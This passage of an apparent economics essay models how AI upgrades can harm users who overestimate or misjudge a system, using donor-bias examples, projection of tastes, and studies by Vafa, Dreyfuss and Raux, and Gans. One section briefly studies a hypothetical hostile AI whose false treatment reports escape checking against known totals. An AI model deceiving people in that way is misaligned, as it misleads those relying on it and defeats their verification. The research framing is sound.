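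Beliefs also move slowly, which is a problem for the premise that an improvement changes people's minds. Biswas and colleagues' participants adjusted their beliefs about the AI's accuracy in the right direction as they saw its results, but only about half as much as they should have. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If someone ended one task thinking the AI was 10 points more accurate, they started the next expecting 3 to 4 points more.

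Slow beliefs give users some protection. Suppose the donor is slow to notice improvements and starts to delegate only when the bias has fallen to 1.5. Their welfare then drops to −2.25 instead of −3.61. If they start only once the bias is below 1, they miss some benefits but never suffer the loss. So the users most at risk are those whose opinions of the AI keep pace with its improvements but stay too high. However, Biswas and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy in each task fixed, so they measured how people learn about a new system, not how they respond to an upgrade. An announcement that a new version is much better could change minds faster than experience does.

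The remaining claim is that the user's own decision would still be better than the AI's. This is often false for tasks with one correct answer, and increasingly so. Someone who hands long division to a computer gives up nothing of value. The claim is easier to defend when the right choice depends on the user's tastes, because a system can reason perfectly and still lack information about them.

In Ellis and Huang's study, for example, the agent that had seen a participant's earlier choices between lotteries matched 99% of the new choices when these were easy, such as when one lottery was plainly better, but only 69% when they were hard. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same earlier choices, did about as well overall as the agent (75% against 74%). This suggests that the agent was limited more by its information about the person than by its intelligence.

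These figures probably exaggerate how much people would lose by delegating. When two lotteries are almost equally attractive, a person loses little by getting the less attractive one, and people do not always make the same choice twice. Choosing also took participants some effort, which an agent would have saved them.

The outside option can be modest. The donor in the main example is no expert and does no research, but giving what they usually give still beats using a system with a bias of 1.9. The premise fails once the bias drops below m, so on any one task continued progress eventually ends the harm. But tasks differ in their stakes, their attention costs and the system's bias, so the same release can move one task out of the harmful range and another into it.

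### Being unsure is different from being wrong

A user who delegates after an improvement can get a worse result than before without having made a mistake. Suppose the donor knows that the system's bias is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 for someone in their position, but cannot tell which. Delegating would lose the donor 0.25 or 2.25, an average of 1.25, so the donor gives the usual amount and loses 1. An upgrade then lowers the two possible biases to 0.3 and 1.3, which reduces the average loss from delegating to 0.89, and the donor rightly delegates. If the bias turns out to be 1.3, the donor loses 1.69, which is more than the 1 they lost before the upgrade.

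Half of such donors end up with −0.09 and half with −1.69. The unlucky half are worse off than before, but the group gains 0.11 on average, and advising the unlucky donors to choose differently would have required information they didn't have. A single bad result after an upgrade therefore does not show that the user misjudged the system. By contrast, all donors who notice only half of a bias of 1.9 end up worse off.

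A person may also have no reliable odds to work with. In Fudenberg and Liang's model of medical treatment, the decision maker gives some weight, η, to the worst case, in which the AI is hostile, and the rest to the best case. This weight reflects the decision maker's caution and need not equal the probability that the AI is hostile.

In their example, a treatment helps four patients in nine. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The decision maker tells the AI to treat four ninths of the patients and lets it choose which ones. A helpful AI could choose only patients who benefit, for a value of 4/9 averaged over all patients, while a hostile one could choose only patients who don't, for −4/9. Someone with η = 5/8 values delegating at −1/9 and prefers to treat nobody, while someone with η = 3/8 values it at 1/9 and relies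 on the AI. When the AI has unrestricted information, the dividing line is always η = 1/2.

The cautious person can do better by limiting the AI. Suppose they let it treat only a sixth of the patients, and give it only information that cannot identify a group in which less than a third would benefit. The best case is then 1/6 and the worst is −1/18. With η = 5/8, this arrangement is worth 1/36, slightly more than treating nobody. The cautious person can therefore delegate sensibly without believing that the system is safe.

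Checking may not resolve such a person's uncertainty. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Fudenberg and Liang describe a treatment that helps 40% of people. An AI system receives a fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A hostile system could report that the treatment helps two thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller one. Comparing this report with the known total of 40% would not expose it as false, even if nobody in the larger group benefits.

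An improvement still cannot make this person worse off by their own measure. If it raises the best and worst results of relying on the AI and leaves the alternatives unchanged, the best available option cannot get worse. The same reasoning applies to a correctly informed user, who knows much more.

Herrmann and colleagues add that a person can sensibly delegate to a system while knowing its judgement is poor. Suppose someone thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price they do not yet know. They can let a forecaster decide whether to take the bet. The forecaster will say either 60% or 40%, and is so underconfident that 60% always means rain and 40% always means no rain. At prices between 40 and 60 cents, the forecaster buys only when it will rain, which is ideal. At other prices, the forecaster does what the person would have done anyway.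 Delegating is therefore never worse, even though the person thinks the forecaster's probabilities are badly off.

This works because the person delegates only bets on rain. Herrmann and colleagues prove that to be willing to delegate *every* decision, the person would have to agree with how the system ranks any two options after learning its beliefs and values. Hardly any real system could meet this standard, and most users don't need it to.

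### Is the improvement to blame?

It is partly right to blame the false belief, rather than the improvement, for the harm. A correctly informed donor would lose nothing when the bias fell from 2.1 to 1.9, and would gain once it fell below 1. Correcting the belief is therefore a better remedy than withholding the improvement, which would leave the donor at −1 permanently.

The false belief existed before the improvement and did no harm then. With a bias of 2.1, a donor who notices only half of it does exactly what a correctly informed donor does. The belief and the improvement produce −3.61 only in combination, so removing either one prevents the loss. The model can't determine which of them is to blame, because that is partly a question about responsibility. To predict how a release will affect users, a developer has to consider the beliefs they actually hold.

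The example needs r to stay near 0.5 as the bias falls, and it is quite sensitive to this. But r may change from one version to the next, and He and colleagues acknowledge that future models may come closer to what people expect. If the upgrade that lowers the bias from 2.1 to 1.9 also raises r from 0.5 to 0.55, the donor expects a loss of 1.09, keeps the decision and is not harmed.

A constant r is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because it means the user notices part of every improvement. When the real bias falls from 2.1 to 1.9, the bias they perceive falls from 1.05 to 0.95. If users don't notice the upgrade at all, the perceived bias stays at 1.05 and r rises to about 0.55 because the real bias is smaller. This is another form of the slow-belief objection.

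A new version might instead lead users to notice less of its bias, because it sounds more human or comes with more persuasive advertising. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.45 while the bias stays at 2.1, the donor starts to delegate and the donor's welfare drops from −1 to −4.41, even though the system's choices have not improved. In general, a new version makes a user worse off when the perceived bias, r times b, falls from above m to below it while the real bias stays above m. He and colleagues collected people's predictions at only one point in time, so their data cannot show whether r tends to rise or fall when a developer releases a new version.

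## Which users lose and which gain

A developer usually releases an upgrade to all its users at once, but users differ in what they would get without it. Some may gain while others lose, so average welfare can rise even when the upgrade hurts a sizeable minority.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose delegating a task is worth q to every user, and every user believes it is worth p. Users differ only in their outside option, v, and they delegate when v is below p. Let G(p) be the share of users with an outside option below p, and let g(p) be the density of users at p, meaning the share of users per point of value around that level. Average welfare W counts q for each user who delegates and v for everyone else. A simple calculation, not a published theorem, shows how it changes as the system improves:

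dW/dq = G(p) − g(p) · (p − q) · (dp/dq)

The first term, G(p), is the gain to people who already delegate, since each gets the full benefit of the improvement. The second term covers the people who start to delegate. Their share of all users is g(p) times dp/dq, the amount users' belief rises for each point of real improvement. They had an outside option of about p and now get q, so each loses p − q, the size of the overestimate.

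Suppose outside options range evenly from 0 to 100. As in the earlier example of three users, an upgrade raises q from 40 to 50, and users always overestimate by 15, so p rises from 55 to 65. The 55% of users who already delegate gain 10 each, which adds 5.5 to average welfare. The 10% with outside options between 55 and 65 start to delegate and get 50. They lose between 5 and 15, or 10 on average, which subtracts 1. Average welfare therefore rises by 4.5, from about 56.9 to 61.4, although a tenth of users are worse off.

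Very similar users can have opposite results. Someone with an outside option of 54 gains 10 from the upgrade, while someone with an outside option of 56 loses 6. Huang and colleagues find similar jumps in behaviour between workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check an AI system's output.

### When the average falls too

In the example, people who switch lose as much on average as existing delegators gain, so average welfare would fall if switchers outnumbered existing delegators. If 20% of users had outside options below 55 and 30% had outside options spread evenly between 55 and 65, existing delegators' gains would add 2 to average welfare and switchers' losses would subtract 3. This could happen when an AI system first looks good enough to take over a task that most people do fairly well themselves.

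A larger overestimate makes each switcher lose more, but it does not always lower the average. If users in the original example overestimated by 40 instead of 15, p would rise from 80 to 90. The switchers would lose 35 each on average, but the 80% of users already delegating would gain 10 each, so the average would again rise by 4.5. The average falls only if the larger overestimate doesn't also mean that many more users were already delegating. For instance, if half of users already delegate and 15% switch, the average rises by 3.5 with an overestimate of 15 but falls by 0.25 with an overestimate of 40.

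Average welfare can also fall if beliefs rise faster than quality. Suppose the developer advertises a minor upgrade heavily, so that p still rises from 55 to 65 but q rises only from 40 to 41. Existing delegators each gain 1, and switchers lose 19 on average. With outside options evenly spread, average welfare drops by 1.35.

Users also differ in how much they overestimate the system, which the average can hide. Suppose half of users judge the system correctly and half overestimate it by 30, so the average overestimate is still 15. The original upgrade again raises average welfare by 4.5, but now only 5% of users lose, by an average of 25 each. Compared with correct beliefs, mistaken beliefs reduce total welfare by twice as much as when everyone overestimates by 15, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

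*When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a product label's effect on welfare depends on the errors of consumers who are close to switching and on how much those errors vary. In one example, a health warning reduces consumption of sugary drinks but makes consumers worse off overall, because people who pay no attention to their health ignore it while people who were already drinking the right amount overreact. News about an AI system could also leave users worse off overall if it mostly changes the minds of people who already judged the system correctly.

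The formula also gives delegation the same value for every user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that people who can easily correct errors care mainly about average performance, while people whose errors are damaging or irreversible care more about avoiding rare, extreme failures. A release with better average performance but more extreme failures could therefore hurt some users even if they understand it perfectly, though such a release would not be an objective improvement.

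### Users who underestimate the system

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some users hesitate to accept predictions even from models that are much more accurate than people. An upgrade can also lower a user's opinion of a system. The table shows one user for each combination, with q again rising from 40 to 50.

| User's belief | Effect of the upgrade on p | Outside option | Before | After | Change |
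|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | rises from 55 to 65 | 60 | keeps the task, gets 60 | delegates, gets 50 | −10 |
| Overestimate | falls from 65 to 55 | 60 | delegates, gets 40 | keeps the task, gets 60 | +20 |
| Underestimate | rises from 25 to 35 | 30 | keeps the task, gets 30 | delegates, gets 50 | +20 |
| Underestimate | falls from 35 to 25 | 30 | delegates, gets 40 | keeps the task, gets 30 | −10 |

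Someone who underestimates the system both before and after an improvement can lose from it only if it lowers their trust. If their trust stays the same or rises, the improvement won't make them stop delegating. They will start delegating only if they believe the system beats their outside option, and because they underestimate the system, it will in fact be better. A user whose belief jumps from too low to too high can lose in the same way as any other overestimator.

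Trust might fall, for example, if a better version expresses uncertainty more often. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites experiments in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on language models, while explanations increased it. The same fall in trust would help the overestimating user in the table and hurt the underestimating one.

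### Unusual tastes

When people want different things, an AI system suits some of them better than others, and self-projection makes this harder for them to see.

He and colleagues study this in a version of the donor model with an unbiased AI. For each charity, a donor's ideal gift is the average person's ideal plus θ, which measures how much more generous the donor is than average. The AI gives the average person's ideal, so it misses by θ and the donor's loss is θ². But a donor who projects expects the AI's gift to be a share ρ of the way from the average ideal to their own, and therefore expects a loss of only (1 − ρ)²θ².

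Suppose again that studying the charity would take too much time, so donors who don't delegate give their usual amount, for a loss of σ². Delegating is worthwhile only when θ is between −σ and σ, but donors delegate whenever it is between −σ/(1 − ρ) and σ/(1 − ρ). Proposition 3 in the paper describes this over-delegation. It also covers occasions when research is quick enough to consider, and shows that even donors who should sometimes delegate do so too readily.

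The table uses σ = 1 and ρ = 0.4, which is close to the typical estimate from the experiment.

| Donor's θ | Loss the donor expects from delegating | What the donor does | What the donor gets | Correctly informed donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.23 | delegates | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 1.2 | 0.52 | delegates | −1.44 | −1 |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | delegates | −2.56 | −1 |
| 1.7 | 1.04 | gives the usual amount | −1 | −1 |
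| 2.5 | 2.25 | gives the usual amount | −1 | −1 |

The donor with θ = 1.7 has more unusual tastes than the donor with θ = 1.6 but does much better. Both would be better off declining to delegate, but only the donor with θ = 1.7 realises this and declines. Proposition 4 states the general result. Among correctly informed users, welfare never rises as tastes become more unusual, because the option to delegate becomes less valuable. Among users who project, welfare jumps upwards at σ/(1 − ρ), which is about 1.67 here. The users who lose most therefore fall below this threshold but have tastes unusual enough that the AI suits them badly without their realising it.

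How many people this affects depends on how much tastes vary. Suppose θ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that tastes vary as much between donors as the right gift varies between charities. Compared with having no AI, about 68% of donors gain 0.71 each on average, 22% lose 0.69 each, and 10% don't delegate and are unaffected. If tastes vary half as much, only about 4.5% lose. Nobody has measured this variation for a real task people delegate, so the 22% is only an illustration.

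Because tastes differ, a system can also become worse for some people as it becomes better aligned with the average person. An update that cut GPT-4o's gift from 49 tokens to the human average of 27 would remove its bias, but it would be worse for a user who wants to give 50, even if that user misjudges nothing.

### What personalization changes

A personalized system avoids this problem if it moves closer to what each user wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls personalization "a genuine Pareto improvement", arguing that people with minority preferences get much better service while service for everyone else stays as good.

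That is true if users don't change what they delegate, but personalization can lead people to over-delegate. Suppose we interpret θ, as He and colleagues suggest, as the part of a user's taste or circumstances that the system hasn't adapted to. Suppose also that personalization removes a fifth of each donor's θ and ρ stays at 0.4. The AI is now closer to every donor's ideal for every charity, except for donors with exactly average tastes, whom it already suited perfectly. A donor whose θ falls from 1.6 to 1.28 was already delegating and gains 0.92. But a donor whose θ falls from 2 to 1.6 starts to delegate, and their payoff drops from −1 to −2.56. If personalization were perfect, θ would be zero for everyone and self-projection would be harmless, because the system would choose what the user would.

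People may also keep projecting their current tastes onto an AI that knows their history. He et al. cite research showing that people project their current tastes onto their past and future selves, and that those tastes may depend on circumstances the AI can't observe. A shopper in a hurry might expect an assistant to know that speed matters today, even though it has learned only from unhurried purchases.

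Some evidence suggests that personalization raises trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy and more competent, although sharing someone's opinions does not in itself make an assistant more competent. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people spent five days using AI models, some of which drew on summaries of earlier conversations. People whose models used the summaries became slightly more likely to accept plausible suggestions than a control group, by 0.17 standard deviations. Accepting more suggestions isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model with information from earlier conversations may give better ones.

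Competition could also make personalization more valuable. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, model AI providers that try to steer users towards the providers' own goals. If providers can treat each user differently, and together meet a condition on how well their goals match users' interests, every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model. If each provider must treat everyone the same, users may get no useful information from the AI models. But the users respond to policies that providers commit to in advance, so the result does not cover users who misjudge what their AI will do.

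### Do the most mistaken users lose most?

For a given system, a user who overestimates it more never does better than an otherwise identical user who overestimates it less. But the more mistaken user may gain from an upgrade that hurts the other. When q rises from 40 to 50, the user with an outside option of 60 who overestimates by 15 starts delegating and drops from 60 to 50. Had they overestimated by 30, they would already have been delegating and would rise from 40 to 50.

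In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) ask when one person's bias is worse than another's in every possible decision. They find that, after a single piece of evidence, one bias is worse in this sense if the less biased person's interpretation always lies between the truth and the more biased person's. Being less overconfident does not guarantee this.

Suppose a system is equally likely to suit a user or not, and a trial succeeds 60% of the time if the system suits the user and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Ann thinks these rates are 80% and 50%, and Ben thinks they are 90% and 60%, so Ben is more overconfident. After one success, the correct chance that the system suits the user is 60%. Ben gets this right because his errors cancel out, but Ann puts it at about 62%. If delegating is worthwhile only above 61%, Ann delegates wrongly and Ben doesn't. But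 Frick and colleagues show that, with enough trials, the more overconfident person does worse.

These comparisons require knowing a system's true value, but a regulator may know only that users disagree about it. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs*, propose judging outcomes without deciding whose belief is right. They call an outcome inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the beliefs of the people involved. For example, suppose two users each have an outside option worth 60. One values the system at 65 and delegates, while the other values it at 55 and keeps the task. Unless the system's true value is exactly 60, one of them has chosen wrongly.

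But if everyone overestimates the system, the truth lies outside the range of their beliefs, so considering only mixtures of those beliefs will miss it. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on this work by studying a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted and must decide which model of the world to use.

### Gains to many, losses to a few

In the example with outside options from 0 to 100, the upgrade's gains are more than five times its losses, so someone who cares only about total welfare would release it. Releasing it is easiest to defend when the same people get both the gains and the losses. If one person has a hundred tasks, with outside options spread evenly from 0 to 100, the upgrade hurts them on about ten tasks but leaves them 450 better off overall. If a hundred people have one task each, about ten of them lose and have no gains to offset the loss. Self-projection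 may concentrate losses on certain people, because a person with unusual tastes is likely to have them across many tasks.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximizing total welfare can conflict with making everyone better off than they would be choosing alone. In its model, an algorithm suggests a shortlist and people choose from it, sometimes making mistakes. The algorithm that maximizes total welfare always suggests the same shortlist, but in some cases only an algorithm that varies its suggestions at random benefits every group. Because people make the final choice, the result applies more directly to recommendations than to full delegation.

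The size of each gain and loss may matter as well as the total. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, argues that many smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one from death, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot. By this standard, gains of 10 for 55% of users can outweigh losses of about 10 for a tenth of them. But if an agent saved a million people one minute each and led one person to delegate a decision that lost them their life savings, the minutes would probably not count at all.

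People accept small risks of serious loss for convenience, such as when they drive to a shop instead of walking. The principle therefore looks too strict if every user knowingly takes the same small risk. But this argument is a weaker defence of the upgrade, because the people who lose have misjudged what they are accepting. How evenly the risk is spread also matters. *On Limited Aggregation* describes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's view that many people's complaints about a low risk of death should not be added together to outweigh one person's certain, serious harm. On that view, a group whose tastes make them almost certain to lose has a stronger complaint than users who each face a small chance of the same loss.

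If the developer can correct users' beliefs, it may not have to choose between the two groups. With correct beliefs, average welfare after the upgrade would be 62.5 instead of 61.4, and no user would be worse off than before.

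## Misjudging which tasks a more capable system can do

An AI system that does some tasks well and others badly is harder to judge correctly, because one overall judgement of its quality is not enough. Nobody can try every task before deciding what to delegate, so someone who has watched a chatbot summarise a meeting accurately has to guess whether it can also work out the tax on an invoice. That question has a right answer, so the guess depends on how people generalise from the few answers they have seen, not on their tastes or their habit of projecting those tastes onto an AI.

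### Better on every question, worse on the chosen ones

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, compare two ways of scoring a language model. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, gives each question a fixed weight p(x), so the model's score is

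Σ p(x) · t(x)

When people decide what to ask a model f, the weights depend on the model. If h(x|f) is the share of their questions to f that are question x, the score is

Σ h(x|f) · t(x)

Suppose a new model correctly answers every question the old one did, and some others too. This is a strict objective improvement, so the new model cannot score lower than the old one on any benchmark. But it can score lower on the questions people choose to ask, because they may ask it different ones.

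In Vafa and colleagues' example, an old model can do all arithmetic but nothing else. A new model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. As a numerical illustration, suppose a student has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 of each kind of calculus. The student correctly gives the old model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 60 right. After seeing the new model solve a multivariable problem, the student assumes it can do any maths and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 80 right, so the success rate on delegated questions falls from 100% to 80%.

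However, the student now gets 20 more correct answers from the model. Whether the student is worse off depends on what they gave up and how much harm the wrong answers do. Suppose a correct answer from the model is worth 1, a wrong answer loses L, and a calculus question the student does alone is worth v after subtracting the effort. The student gets 60 + 40v with the old model and 80 − 20L with the new one.

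| Worth of doing a calculus question alone (v) | Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| 0 | 3 | 60 | 20 | −40 |

The success rate falls by the same amount in every row, but the student gains from the new model in the first row, because they would have left the calculus blank and can throw away wrong answers at no loss. The upgrade makes the student worse off only if the added failures and the student's abandoned work outweigh the added successes, which here means that 2v + L is more than 1.

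Vafa and colleagues also prove that this kind of reversal is possible for almost any pair of models where one is at least as good as the other on every question. The only requirement is that the better model gets at least one question wrong and the worse model gets at least one right. If people ask the better model only a question it fails, and the worse model only a question it can answer, the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. The proof allows any choice of questions, however absurd, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen, which depends on how people actually choose.

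### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the way people extend what they have seen of a model to new questions. The function takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a new question, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer the new question correctly.

To measure it, they ran a survey in which people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, covering subjects from law and medicine to logic puzzles, and the team collected 18,972 of these judgements.

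In a pilot with randomly paired questions, seeing one answer usually didn't change people's minds, so the team favoured pairs where a change seemed likely. This gave them more to learn from, but the dataset overstates how often people generalise.

They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would change their mind. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time. A simpler method based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's inferences therefore depend predictably on what the questions are about. People also react more to failure. For random pairs of questions, BERT's average predicted chance of a changed belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

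Some of these inferences were wrong but understandable. Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after some teammates swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that the model could solve the same kind of problem with the positions changed, but it failed.

### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues used their trained predictor to compare eight language models. For each of 500 sampled pairs of questions, they estimated b, how strongly a person would believe that the model would answer the second question correctly after seeing its answer to the first. The model scored b if its second answer was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong, where α is the weight on wrong answers. They divided each model's total by the highest possible total. A model scores well if people trust it when it is right and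 doubt it when it is wrong.

Each α corresponds to a user who delegates only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α). An α of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 gives 99%. The table shows the scores of four of the models.

| Confidence threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
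| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%, where the small Alpaca model scored best. A different scoring formula gave GPT-4 the same ranks. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

This is weak evidence that anyone would be worse off with GPT-4. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means people would, on average, give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The difference is tiny, and it comes from a sample of 500 pairs in which the strongest model has the fewest wrong answers.

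The deployment was also simulated, so nobody delegated anything, and BERT estimated what people would believe. Someone who really required 99% confidence would seldom delegate when their confidence was near 62%, whichever model they had.

Dividing by the highest possible total also matters because it removes a stronger model's main advantage, which is making fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, a strong one gets 20 wrong, and people delegate in proportion to their confidence. They would give the weak model about 30 questions it gets wrong (61% of 50) and the strong model about 12 (62% of 20). The strong model would do much less damage, even though people are slightly worse at spotting where it will fail.

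The results therefore support the narrower claim that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's serious mistakes than those of much weaker models. Even this claim is dated, because newer models have replaced all eight models in the study, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as people came to understand AI better.

### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller survey on school chemistry and logic puzzles. Respondents saw answers from either people or AI models and did not know which. Their confidence predicted people's performance better than the models' performance, as one would expect if respondents judged every answer as though a person had given it.

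*Human Learning about AI*, by Dreyfuss and Raux, tests the hypothesis that people assume whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. If someone fails a simple sum, it is sensible to doubt that they can do algebra, but the same inference about an AI can be badly wrong.

One study used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its success had no relation to how hard people found a problem. Participants were paid for predicting how either a random person or ChatGPT would do. They expected both to do worse on problems that people find hard. Difficulty lowered their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as for a person, when it should not have lowered them at all. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more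 after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

A further experiment shows how this affects delegation. 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each whether their pick had succeeded. On the easy problems, people succeeded 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On the hard problems, people succeeded 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. Participants then made a final choice for ten problems of each type. The expected results of three possible choices are:

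| Final choice | Easy problems right | Hard problems right | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| AI for hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when the experiment presented it as a plain "black box". Those who over-delegated got 1.2 fewer correct answers than they would have with the best policy, but 3.1 more than with no AI. Refusing the AI altogether was therefore a much worse mistake in this experiment.

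An upgrade can still hurt someone who reasons this way. Suppose the AI always solves 66% of the easy problems, and an upgrade raises its success on the hard ones from 20% to 30%. Before the upgrade, people are better at both types, so the user assigns every problem to people and gets 10.1. Afterward, the AI is better than people at the hard problems. If the user concludes it must be better at the easy ones too and delegates everything, they get 9.6, 0.5 less than before. A correctly informed user would delegate only the hard problems and get 10.8.

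Dreyfuss and Raux find a similar pattern in a theoretical model of a technology that improves over time. People who judge how difficult a task is for AI by how difficult it is for humans adopt AI later than they should, because its failures at tasks that are easy for humans put them off. They then use it for too many tasks.

Projection can also make people abandon a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than advice about baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Most of Dewey's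 answers are very useful, so many of these parents may have missed out on good advice.

People may also expect AI's abilities to be more even across tasks than they are. In a January 2023 experiment for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Without feedback, they expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they had, compared with 0.8 more for another person. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less between types of question, which fits the weaker effect of difficulty that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT. People seem to expect the same things to be easy and hard for an AI as for a person, but with smaller differences between them.

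### Long gaps and average scores

Even a user who knows a system's average score can misjudge how well it will do for them. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Joshua Gans explains this by comparing a system's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions with known answers. The system answers questions between pylons by filling in from the nearby ones, which is less reliable when the pylons are farther apart.

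Suppose a bridge's pylons are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres, but in every 10 metres a traveller spends 2 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark with one question per span counts short and long spans equally, which makes the bridge look safer than a traveller will find it. If the pylons are placed at random, users encounter twice the error this benchmark suggests.

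Gans treats scaling, or building larger models with more data and computing power, as adding pylons. A new pylon in the middle of every span halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The system improves everywhere except at the old pylons, where it was already perfect, but the traveller still spends 80% of the walk on the longer spans. The spans now average 2.5 metres, but the span a user is on averages 3.4 metres over the walk, which is still 36% longer.

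The model also shows how trusting the average can lead to a loss. Using the system is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the error the user can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. The average error on a span is a sixth of its length. In the table, q = 1, so a span is worth crossing only if it is shorter than 6 metres. The table compares three users, two of whom must use the system for every task or for none. The last three columns show what each user gets per task.

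| Spans (metres) | Error on the benchmark | Error in actual use | Trusts the benchmark | Knows the error in use | Knows which span they are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 | 1.67 | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.83 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Upgrading from spans of 4 and 16 metres to spans of 2 and 8 makes the user who trusts the benchmark worse off. They see the benchmark error fall below 1 and start to use the system for everything, although the error they meet in use is 1.13. Like the donor, they over-delegate, but they do so because they have read an accurate average and wrongly taken it as the error they will meet. The user who knows the error in use doesn't delegate and loses nothing.

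A user who abstains also gives up the short spans, where the system works well. A user who knows which span they are on can use the system only on the short ones, and this knowledge is worth 0.13. Once the long spans are down to 4 metres, the system is worth using on every span and the knowledge adds nothing. With randomly placed pylons, knowing the reliability of each answer is worth most when a user who knew only the average error in use would be indifferent between using the system and not using it. It is then worth about a third as much as a perfect answer.

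These results depend on how the tasks and pylons are spread. Gans assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge, but people ask some questions far more often than others, and developers have good reason to cover those first. If most users stay on the well-built part of the bridge, a benchmark full of obscure questions could make the system look worse than they will find it. The proportions also stay the same under scaling because Gans assumes that new pylons are placed without regard to where the gaps are. A developer could instead put each new pylon in the longest gap. Splitting an 8-metre span in half reduces the average error in use 16 times as much as splitting a 2-metre one, but the developer gets equal credit for both on a benchmark with one question per span.

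Current models can also use more computing power to reason about a hard question. In Gans's model, this limits the error on the longest spans but takes extra time or money. The extra reasoning may not be worthwhile on every question, so it is most valuable to users who can tell which questions need it.

Gans also shows that cautious users can miss improvements. If they never return to tasks where an old version failed, they won't discover that a new one can do them. In the example of the student with the maths questions, the arithmetic was already perfect, so the upgrade affected the student only through the calculus they handed over. A more cautious student would have done all the calculus themselves, and the upgrade would have made no difference to them.

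### Consultants with and without AI

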